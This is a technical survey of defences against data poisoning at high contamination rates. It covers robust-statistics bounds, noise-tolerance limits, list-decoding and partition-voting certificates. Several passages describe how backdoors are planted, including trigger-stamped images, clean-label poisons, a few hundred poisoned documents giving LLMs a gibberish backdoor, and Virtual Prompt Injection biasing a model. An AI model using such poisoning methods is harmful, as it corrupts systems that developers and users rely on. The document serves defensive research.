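# Defences against data poisoning when much or most of the training data is corrupted

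## What poisoning is and how contamination is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model does something its developer did not intend. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker alters only the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning is possible because developers train on data they did not make and cannot check item by item, such as photographs and text from the web, labels from crowd workers and datasets bought from vendors. The research goes back at least to attacks on support vector machines in 2012 and now covers large language models. Most defences assume that the attacker controls a few per cent of the samples. It is much less clear how well they work when the attacker controls a fifth, half or all of the samples.

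Poisoning attacks are usually classified by the attacker's goal, as in the surveys *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). An indiscriminate attack, also called an untargeted or availability attack, lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph or an odd phrase in a prompt. The backdoor attacker therefore needs to influence both the training data and, later, the model's inputs.

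Indiscriminate attacks generally need the most poison because the attacker has to shift the whole model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data could cause a 10% increase in test error. Indiscriminate attacks have mostly succeeded against simple models, such as linear classifiers. A large neural network can memorise the bad samples and still do well on clean inputs, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Targeted and backdoor attacks generally need a smaller share of the data, according to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024). They are also harder to notice because the model's score on an ordinary test set barely changes.

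### How the poison gets in

An attacker can poison a training set by inserting new samples, altering the content of existing ones, or changing their labels. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) sort attacks into those that change only labels, only features (the pixels or the words), or both. The standard backdoor attack on an image classifier changes both. The attacker picks a few photographs at random, stamps a small pattern on each, labels them all "bird", for example, and puts them into the training set. The model then learns to associate the pattern with that label. Deleting samples is also poisoning, but Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that hardly anyone studies it.

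A person can easily see that a photograph of a truck labelled "bird" is mislabelled. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and a person looking through them would spot the wrong labels. Clean-label poison is harder to spot because its labels look correct to a human. Stamping the trigger only on real birds fails as an attack because the model can already recognise the birds without learning the trigger. Even with a quarter of a class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class of ten. Turner and colleagues solved this by first distorting the birds slightly, so that a model finds them hard to classify but a person still sees a bird. With 75 such images,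 the attack worked more than half the time for half of the classes.

Human review is a weak safeguard against poison that changes only a sample's features. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, people did little better than chance at finding such samples, though they were good at finding samples with changed labels.

The stage of training at which the poison arrives also matters. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) separates three cases: training a model from scratch on labelled data, self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled data, and fine-tuning an existing model on a smaller dataset. In all three, the defender runs the training. Fendley and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for that situation, and "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

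### Proofs and tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies each test input separately, giving a number of changes to the training set that provably cannot alter the model's answer on that input. It counts insertions and deletions, so altering a sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Other certificates are statistical and bound the model's average accuracy or loss, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. They do not guarantee the model's answer on any particular input.

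An empirical defence has been tested against known attacks but has no proof that it works. Some such defences find and remove poisoned samples, some inspect a trained model for signs of a backdoor, and others try to remove the backdoor or change the training procedure so that the model never learns it. Good test results can still be misleading. Pan and colleagues tested seven earlier detectors and their own in 56 attack settings, and the results of most varied greatly with the attack and the share of poison. All seven earlier detectors failed on one clean-label attack.

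### The measures on a small example

A training set might have 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten labels. An attacker stamps a trigger on 50 of the 100 bird photographs and leaves their labels unchanged. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of all training samples that the attacker has inserted or altered, is 5%. The in-class share, meaning the poisoned share of the samples that carry one label, is 50% for birds and zero for the other nine labels.

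A detector flags 60 of the photographs, 40 poisoned and 20 clean. Its recall, the share of poisoned samples it flags, is 40 of 50, or 80%. (Zeng and colleagues call this the poison filtering rate.) Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags, is 20 of 950, or about 2%. The developer discards the flagged photographs and trains on the remaining 940, called the kept set, which still contains ten poisoned ones.

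Recall and false positive rate do not depend on how much of the data is poisoned, but the fraction of poison in the kept set does. Suppose the attacker had poisoned 500 of the 1,000 photographs and the detector had the same recall and false positive rate. The kept set would then hold 100 poisoned photographs among about 590, or 17%, compared with 1% when only 5% of the photographs were poisoned.

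The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the developer tests the trained model on 200 new photographs, 20 of them birds. Turner and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, here birds, so the developer adds the trigger only to the other 180. If the model classifies 45 of them as birds, the attack success rate is 25%.

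Measuring certified accuracy requires a different kind of model, a certified classifier. Suppose the developer trains one that labels 160 of the 200 test photographs correctly, and 110 of those 160 have certificates for six changes or more. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its certified accuracy at six changes is 55%. An inserted photograph counts as one change and an altered one as two, so the attack in this example, with 50 altered birds, comes to 100 changes, far more than those certificates cover. Certified accuracy is deliberately pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose a new set of changes, up to the full limit, for each test input.

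The success of an attack on a language model is often a matter of degree. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor makes a model speak ill of a politician, and a second model rates the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. It tracks the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counts a rise above 50 as a successful attack.

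### What a percentage refers to

Both *NT-ML* (2025) and the review by Fendley and colleagues define the poisoning rate as above, with all training samples in the denominator. Many authors use the same term with a different denominator. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), the "poisoning rate" is the share of samples with the target label that are poisoned. Turner and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They run their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. The main text gives percentages of a single class, so 75 images are 1.5%, but an appendix on the older, mislabelled attack gives percentages of the whole dataset, so the same number of images is 0.15%. Their most extreme setting, with 100% of a class poisoned, is a poisoning rate of 10% when all training samples are counted.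 The abstract of *Narcissus* (2022) gives both figures for its attack, 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, and with illustrative sizes for the other two collections, "10% poisoned" could mean any of the following.

| 10% of what | Poisoned samples | Relation to the 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | 5,000 | 10% |
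| One class | 500 | 1% |
| A fine-tuning set of 2,000 | 200 | None; the images used earlier may all be clean |
| A trusted set of 1,000 | 100 | None; the training set may hold any amount of poison |

The fine-tuning row matters most for language models. When Das and colleagues report a rate of 100%, they mean that every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned, but the model had already been through ordinary pretraining. The overall rate can also be low when one part of the data is heavily poisoned. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger followed by compliant answers, always using equal numbers of the last two. A mixture of 800, 100 and 100 examples would have an overall poisoning rate of 10%, but half of the harmful questions, the only data that bears on the behaviour under attack,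 would be poisoned.

The trusted set, which many papers call a base set, is a small collection that the defender believes to be clean and uses as a reference. A contamination rate that would be trivial in the training set can ruin a defence if it occurs in the trusted set. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image into a trusted set of 100, the recall of one leading detector fell from 99.95% to 3.11%.

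Some papers report contamination as a count instead of a percentage. Levine and Feizi certify that half of the CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label under up to nine insertions or deletions, which is about 0.02% of the training set. Souly and colleagues argue that the count is what matters for backdoors. They trained language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If that holds more widely, a low percentage of poisoned data doesn't make a very large dataset safe, and two studies that both report 1% on datasets of different sizes have not tested the same attack. For model poisoning, another convention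 defines the rate as the share of training steps that the attacker has poisoned.

### Why studies assume little poison, and when there may be a lot

The first backdoor experiments, in 2017, did not assume a low poisoning rate. Turner and colleagues note that the adversary in that work trained the model himself, so nobody studied closely how many poisoned samples he needed. Low rates came with the now standard scenario, in which an outsider slips samples into someone else's data. Das and colleagues put the usual ceiling at about 5% and attribute it to two limits on the outsider, who can reach only a small part of the data and must not alert the developer. Fendley and colleagues give the same two reasons. A higher rate also does not always help the attacker much. In one text attack that Fendley and colleagues reproduce, the success rate climbed steeply between 1% and 5% poisoning and then showed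 diminishing returns up to 40%.

For data scraped from the web, even 5% is more than an attacker could realistically control. The best-known estimate, which *SAGE* (2026) repeats, is that someone could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining of language models used rates such as 0.1%. Pan and colleagues allow the attacker to control up to half of the training set, which is roughly the point where a defender begins to need outside information to tell which part of the data is clean.

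These limits apply only when the attacker is an outsider. A fine-tuning set is small and may come from a single supplier. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often collect such data through outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of attacks through the web. Zeng and colleagues note that a developer who buys data from a particular vendor may have no part of it that can be trusted. A dishonest vendor who provides the entire set can choose any poisoning rate.

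Poisoned data can also come from another model. In an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection, which Das and colleagues use in their experiments, the attacker takes prompts about some topic, adds an instruction such as "describe this politician negatively", and has a capable "teacher" model write the answers. The attacker then removes the instruction and pairs the slanted answers with the original prompts. The teacher in this attack is sound, but a developer who let a compromised model write the training answers could unknowingly end up with much the same dataset. The poisoned share would then depend on how often the prompts triggered the bad behaviour. It would be small if the bias concerned one politician and close to 100% if it affected every answer.

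Poisoning rates are highest when the model builder is malicious. Das and colleagues consider someone who fine-tunes an open model to spread a slanted view and publishes it on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. This builder has no one to hide the data from and can poison all of it, so Das and colleagues test rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The users who download the model then need protection, but they have no training data to filter, so they can only try to repair the model or monitor its output.

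## What is possible once clean data are no longer the majority

An attacker who supplies half of a training set can make it impossible to tell which half is honest. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 photographs of an unfamiliar bird, 500 labelled "hawk" and 500 labelled "falcon". The bird may be a hawk, in which case the attacker supplied the photographs labelled "falcon", or it may be a falcon, in which case the attacker supplied those labelled "hawk". If the attacker uses the same kind of photograph as the honest supplier, the developer receives the same dataset in either case.

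A defence takes a dataset and returns an answer. The dataset is the same in both worlds, so a deterministic defence gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Randomness doesn't solve this, because a defence that answers "hawk" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time in world A but only 30% of the time in world B. No defence can be right more than half the time in both worlds, however much data or computing power it uses. An attacker with more than half of the data can do at least as well as one with exactly half, by matching the honest samples one for one and splitting the surplus evenly between the two labels.

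*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same argument about estimating an average. If an attacker supplies half the data, with the same distribution as the real half but shifted a long way, nothing in the data indicates which half has the true average.

The argument holds only if the attacker can imitate data from a complete alternative world and the developer would find that world believable. A bird guide, one photograph of known origin, or a mistake in the imitation could show the developer which data are real. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, note that it may be possible to find a few points that lie very close to a straight line even when 99% of the data are noise. Random noise is unlikely to produce a second, equally convincing line, but an attacker could deliberately add one.

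### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the standard statistical measure of how much bad data an estimate can withstand. It is the smallest fraction of the data that someone would have to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The mean and the median have very different breakdown points.

| Numbers replaced | Data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.52 | 1.5 |
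| One | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1,000 | 201.16 | 1.5 |
| Two | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1,000, 1,000 | 400.84 | 1.5 |
| Three | 1.3, 1.4, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 600.54 | 1,000 |

A single bad number can make the mean arbitrarily wrong, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n for a sample of n numbers. The median breaks down only when at least half the numbers are bad, but it then fails abruptly. The *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* describes a game in which a player alters a sample one number at a time to drive up the median. After nine moves the median is still about zero, and the tenth raises it to about 100.

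No reasonable estimate of location has a higher breakdown point than the median. "Reasonable" here means translation equivariant, so that adding c to every number in the data adds c to the estimate. Davies and Gather prove that the breakdown point of any such estimate is at most one half (for a finite sample, (n+1)/2 rounded down, divided by n). Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives an identity that shows why. Given six numbers, an attacker could either add c to the first three or subtract c from the last three. The first altered dataset is the second with c added to every number, so the two estimates must differ by exactly c. At least one of them must therefore lie c/2 or more from the original estimate. Since c can be as large as the attacker likes, changing half the numbers can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The hawk and falcon argument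 works the same way, with a change of label instead of a shift.

The bound does not hold without the equivariance condition. An estimate that always returns 7 has a breakdown point of one, because corrupted data cannot move it. He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a less obvious example, an ordinary estimate cut off at −n and n, which can never become infinite. He regards such constructions as mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the concept. Limiting an estimate can be justified, though, when the possible range is known beforehand, as it is for average human body temperature. Davies and Gather accept that such prior knowledge, which like the bird guide comes from outside the data, can give a breakdown point of one.

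A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, and the estimate can become much less accurate long before it breaks down. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, therefore count how many outliers a dataset can hold before the estimate is noticeably worse than on clean data. When their method estimates a vector of d numbers from measurements with noise variance σ², it can tolerate on the order of σ²d outliers. For d = 100 and σ² = 1, that is around 100 outliers, whether the dataset has ten thousand samples or ten million. Beyond that point the error grows with the outliers' share of the data, so it can still be small in a very large dataset.

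The one-half bound does not apply neatly to classifiers either, because a classifier's error rate can't go to infinity. Davies and Gather show that a penalised form of logistic regression, a standard classification method, has a breakdown point close to one, meaning that its coefficients stay finite as long as a handful of the original samples remain. A classifier with finite coefficients may still be useless, and a proposal by He would count a classifier as broken when it does no better than random guessing.

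### How a small minority can force errors

For a classifier, a more useful measure is the error rate that an attacker can force. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a model in which each training sample has a fixed probability p of coming from the attacker, who can make it anything. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below e unless p is less than e/(1+e). Guaranteeing 1% error therefore requires less than 0.99% poison, and guaranteeing 10% error requires less than about 9%.

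The proof applies the symmetry argument to a small corner of the data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clean photographs, ten of which show one rare species, and the task is to label each animal "bird" or "not a bird". In world A the rare species is a bird and in world B it is not. The attacker adds ten more photographs of the species with the wrong label. The developer now has ten photographs of it labelled "bird" and ten labelled "not a bird", and would have the same dataset in either world. Any fixed rule gets the species wrong in one of the two worlds, and the species makes up 1% of the clean data. The attacker has contributed 10 of 1,010 photographs, or 0.99%, which is exactly e/(1+e) for e = 1%. (Kearns and Li use four inputs and treat positive and negative examples separately, but the arithmetic is the same.)

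An attacker therefore needs only as many samples as the honest suppliers provide on the targeted inputs, which can be far less than half of the data. In the example, under 1% of the whole dataset is poisoned, but half of the photographs of the rare species are. Solved for the error, the formula gives p/(1−p), where p is the poisoned fraction of the data. An attacker who controls 20% of the data can force an error of 25%, and one who controls a third can force an error of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

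The theorem covers every algorithm, every sample size and almost every class of rules. The class only has to contain two rules that each accept some input the other rejects, with at least one input that both accept and one that both reject. The theorem limits what a developer can promise without knowing more about the data, because it makes the demanding assumption that the learner must cope with every possible distribution. One such distribution puts exactly 1% of its weight on a single input on which the two rules disagree. In a real dataset the attacker may find no such input, so 1% poison will not always cause 1% error.

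Some tasks have a much lower limit. Kearns and Li show that if the learner sees only positive examples and the rule has the form "all of these attributes are present", the tolerable rate of corruption is below e/(n−1), where e is the target error and n is the number of attributes to choose from. With 100 attributes and a target error of 1%, that is about 0.01%.

Randomised rules, which can toss a coin to choose a label, do somewhat better. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for such rules, but this bound does not. A rule that guessed at random on the rare species would be wrong about it half the time in both worlds, so its error would be 0.5% instead of 1%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that this halving is possible in general and that no learner can do better. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning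 Theory* (2025) gives the limit on p as 2e/(1+2e), about 1.96% for an error of 1%, which agrees with Blanc's result for randomised rules.

### When the attacker chooses which samples to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's model, known as malicious noise, chance decides which samples the attacker controls. In the nasty noise model, the attacker has access to the finished dataset and chooses which samples to corrupt. In the bird example, a nasty attacker would relabel five of the ten photographs of the rare species without adding any. This creates the same tie by corrupting only 0.5% of the data, so the attacker can force a fixed rule to an error of 2p.

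Blanc gives the best achievable error for each case, which works out as follows.

| Share of data corrupted | Chance picks the samples, fixed rule | Chance picks, randomised rule | Attacker picks the samples, fixed rule | Attacker picks, randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 30% |

The last column falls to 1%, 10% and 20% if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, which it can learn from a large enough set of clean, unlabelled inputs. A developer who can get trustworthy photographs but can't afford to have them labelled therefore still benefits. Blanc also points out that the bounds for fixed rules depend on a single input that appears often in the data, as the rare species does in the example. Where no input is that common, a fixed rule can do about as well as a randomised one.

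These figures do not account for computing time. To reach the limits for fixed rules, a learner can search for the rule that disagrees with the fewest training samples, but that search may be infeasible. Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that, even for linear classifiers, the problem is NP-hard once any fixed fraction of the data is corrupt, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is believed to exist.

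Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, find that letting the attacker choose which samples to corrupt makes little difference to algorithms that run in a reasonable time and must work for every distribution of inputs. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently at some rate of malicious noise can also be learned efficiently at the same rate of nasty noise, though the error rises from e to about e(1−p) + p.

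If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, say 1,000, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some rate of malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy at a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise. The construction relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and nothing suggests that ordinary image or text data behave like this. It does rule out a general way to convert a defence against randomly placed poison into one against chosen poison at a similar rate. Such a conversion exists for algorithms that disregard contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels), but it halves the noise rate the algorithm can tolerate. The algorithm that does well in the construction instead uses these pairs as clues, because at least one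 sample in each pair must have come from the attacker.

### Random errors are much less harmful

Learners can tolerate far more bad data when the errors are random than when an attacker chooses them. Suppose there are two labels and each training label is flipped at random with probability p. A classifier with true error e will then disagree with the training labels at an expected rate of p + (1−2p)e. As long as p is below one half, this rate rises with e, so the classifier with the lowest expected disagreement also has the lowest true error. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that learning from noisy labels is possible because the noise preserves this ranking of classifiers.

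With 40% of the labels flipped, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 41% of the labels and one with 15% true error disagrees with 43%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many samples. When half the labels are flipped, the gap disappears and every label is a fair coin toss, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* puts it. Algorithms for learning from noisy labels often need an upper bound on the noise rate. Diochnos shows that when the noise is random, the learner can estimate this bound from the data.

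With more than two labels, learning is possible even when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 90% of its labels are redrawn uniformly at random. Of every 100 photographs of birds, about ten keep their original label and nine of the other 90 are labelled "bird" again by chance. About 19% of the bird photographs are then labelled correctly, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 9%. Although about 81% of the labels are wrong, "bird" is still about twice as common on these photographs as any other label. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) made this kind of result well known, reporting that neural networks could still learn when random labels far outnumbered correct ones.

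An attacker would use the same wrong label throughout, rather than spreading errors across classes as random noise does. If the attacker relabels photographs of birds as "truck", that becomes the most common label on them once more than half are relabelled. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this takes just over 2,500 relabelled images, or about 5% of the training set. Experiments with 80% or 90% random label noise therefore provide no evidence that a model would withstand even 6% deliberate poisoning.

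Random errors in the inputs, rather than the labels, can also be harmful. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, discuss data in which each attribute of an input flips at random with its own unknown probability. Earlier work showed that if those probabilities exceed 2e, no algorithm can guarantee an error below e, however much data it has. The proof again uses two worlds that produce the same dataset.

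### Returning a list of answers

The symmetry argument still allows a developer to narrow the possibilities down to "hawk or falcon". Charikar and colleagues use this idea to learn from data that are mostly bad. Their algorithm receives n data points. A fraction a of them come from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything, including points that an attacker chose after seeing the good ones. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This approach is called list-decodable learning, a notion that Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008.

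If 10% of the data are clean, the list needs about ten entries. An attacker who controls the other 90% can build nine fake groups, each as large and as plausible as the real one, so any method that returns fewer than ten answers must omit a group that could be real. The attacker can't do much better than this, because bad points that resemble the good ones hardly shift the answer, and the algorithm can put those that stand apart in a separate group. Even at 10% of the data, the real group is large enough for the algorithm to find.

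The algorithm gives every data point its own copy of the model's parameters and fits each copy to its own point, while keeping all the copies inside a small ellipsoid. The bad points can then influence the good ones only by stretching the ellipsoid. If they stretch it much, the algorithm can identify them as outliers and remove them. It then groups the remaining copies into clusters, runs again on each cluster and returns one candidate per cluster.

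When the algorithm estimates an average, at least one candidate is guaranteed to lie within a constant times σ√(log(2/a)/a) of the true average, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean data in every direction. The algorithm returns at most a constant times 1/a candidates and needs at least d/a data points in d dimensions. If at least 51% of the data are clean, one candidate is enough.

| Clean fraction a | Order of the list length, 1/a | √(log(2/a)/a), in units of σ |
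|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 23 |

Reducing the clean share of the data from half to a tenth therefore makes the error bound about three times larger. Charikar and colleagues do not give the constant in the bound, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. They also prove a more general version for other models, which lets the developer accept less accuracy in exchange for a shorter list. With 10% clean data, one setting allows up to 20 entries and another allows at most ten, but the bound for the shorter list is about three times weaker.

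In high dimensions, an error of several σ is small compared with the spread of the clean data. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical clean point lies about 32σ from the true average.

Researchers do not know whether 1/√a is the best achievable rate. Charikar and colleagues prove that some error is unavoidable even when the clean data are known to follow a normal distribution, but their lower bound grows only as σ√log(1/a), which is about 1.5σ when 10% of the data are clean. They note that an efficient algorithm with a better rate than 1/√a would improve on the best known methods for a standard clustering problem, which suggests that such an algorithm may be hard to find. Later researchers extended the approach. Cheraghchi and colleagues mention work by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2018) on averages and mixtures of normal distributions, and two independent algorithms for linear regression, by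 Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) and by Raghavendra and Yau (2020).

Lists don't work for every problem. Cheraghchi and colleagues prove that when noise affects the attributes, some simple classes of rules, such as a majority vote among half of the attributes, require a list that grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which makes it too long to be useful.

### Choosing from the list with a few verified samples

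A developer usually needs one answer, and a small amount of verified data can select it from a list of candidates. In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the learner has the large untrusted dataset plus samples that are guaranteed to come from the clean distribution. To pick from a list of m candidates, the learner needs a number of verified samples proportional to log m. Each additional sample makes a wrong candidate less likely to fit best by chance, so a list of 20 needs only a few more samples than a list of 10.

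Conversely, if a method can learn from three verified samples, a developer with none could repeatedly pick three samples at random from the untrusted data and run the method as if they were verified. If 10% of the data are clean, all three samples will be clean about once in 1,000 attempts, so a few thousand attempts would very probably produce a list containing a good answer, whereas a developer with three verified samples would need only one attempt.

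The developer could also ignore the untrusted data and average the k verified points, with an error of about σ√(d/k) in d dimensions. Matching the 5.5σ in the table would take about 33 verified points in 1,000 dimensions and about 33,000 in a million, while picking from the list would still take only a few. This comparison sets the unknown constant to one. The untrusted data are therefore most valuable when the problem has many dimensions and verified samples are expensive. The guarantee depends entirely on the verified samples being clean and coming from the right distribution, and practical detectors that use a trusted set have the same weakness.

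### Why these guarantees do not extend to deep networks

The symmetry argument applies to deep networks as much as to any other procedure, but the positive results do not. Charikar and colleagues assume that the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is convex, roughly meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. The results about lists assume that the bowl also curves upward at some minimum rate everywhere. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so it meets neither assumption.

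The bounds can be uninformative even for much simpler models. For a linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss, the bound on excess loss is on the order of 1/√a, where a is the clean fraction, and 1/√a is always at least 1. A classifier that ignores its input and gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous" in this case.

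The theory also generally requires at least as many clean samples as the model has parameters. A network with ten million parameters would need ten million clean samples, or 100 million samples in total if only 10% were clean. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 routinely fall short of this requirement because they have far more parameters than the dataset has images.

Even if the theory covered deep networks, it would not protect against backdoors, because its guarantee concerns the average loss on clean data, which a backdoor barely affects. The accurate model that the list is certain to contain could therefore have a backdoor. If the list also contained a sound model, testing both on a few verified photographs without the trigger would not distinguish them.

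## Certificates from splitting the data and voting

Deep Partition Aggregation, a certified defence by Levine and Feizi, works with deep networks because its proof assumes nothing about how a network learns. The developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. An inserted sample lands in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. The guarantee also covers backdoors, because it applies to each test input as the models receive it, including any trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

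### From votes to a certificate

A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number, assigns each sample to one of k parts. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and take the remainder after division by k. The result depends on that image alone, so an attacker can't move the image to another part by inserting, deleting or reordering other images. The developer then trains one model per part. Levine and Feizi sort the samples within each part and fix the random seed to make training exactly repeatable, so that an untouched part always produces the same model. At test time each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the lower-numbered class.

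Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. The certificate is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

certificate = ⌊(n_c − max(n_r + t_r)) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_r is the number for a rival class r. The term t_r is 1 if r would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all rivals r.

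Suppose a developer splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 and trains one model on each. For one test photograph, 160 models vote "bird", 60 vote "truck" and 30 vote for other classes. If "bird" wins ties, the certificate is 50, because 50 corrupted votes would bring both counts to 110 and one more would make "truck" win. If "truck" wins ties, the certificate is 49. Fifty samples are 0.1% of the training set. The certificate of 50 covers 50 insertions or deletions but only 25 altered images, because an altered image may hash to a new part and so affect two models.

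Benchmark studies train on clean data and calculate how much the data could be poisoned without changing each answer. In practice, a developer starts with data that may already be poisoned, but the same theorem still applies. If an answer is certified against up to 50 insertions and deletions, and the dataset differs from its clean version by no more than that, training on the clean version would have produced the same answer.

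### The ceiling of k/2 samples

Even a unanimous vote of 250 to 0 certifies only about 125 samples, or 0.25% of the data. In general the ceiling is k/2 samples. As a share of the training set, it depends only on the size of the parts:

| Samples per part | Highest possible certificate, as a share of the training set |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 200 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 5 | 10% |

To approach the one-half limit of the previous section, the developer would have to train each model on a single sample.

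The ceiling is this low because the proof treats each model as a black box and assumes that if the attacker tampers with even one sample in a part, that part's vote goes to the strongest rival class. A single bad image among 200 would rarely do that much damage, but the proof cannot rule it out. If 1% of the samples are poisoned at random, the chance that a part of 200 samples contains no poison is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so only about 33 of the 250 models are certain to be unaffected.

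An attacker who could choose which part each sample lands in would do even better. Wang and Feizi make this choice harder by replacing the plain sum of pixels with a randomly weighted sum. This doesn't change the certificate, because the proof already assumes that the attacker can choose perfectly.

### More parts, weaker models

Using more parts raises the ceiling, but each model is then trained on fewer samples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

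| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 500 |
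| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that voting makes up for weak models. A network trained on 20 digits is wrong half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such networks is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts raises the largest possible certificate fivefold but lowers the median, because the votes are more divided and the winning class's lead shrinks. The largest median in the table, 509 changes, is 0.85% of the MNIST training set.

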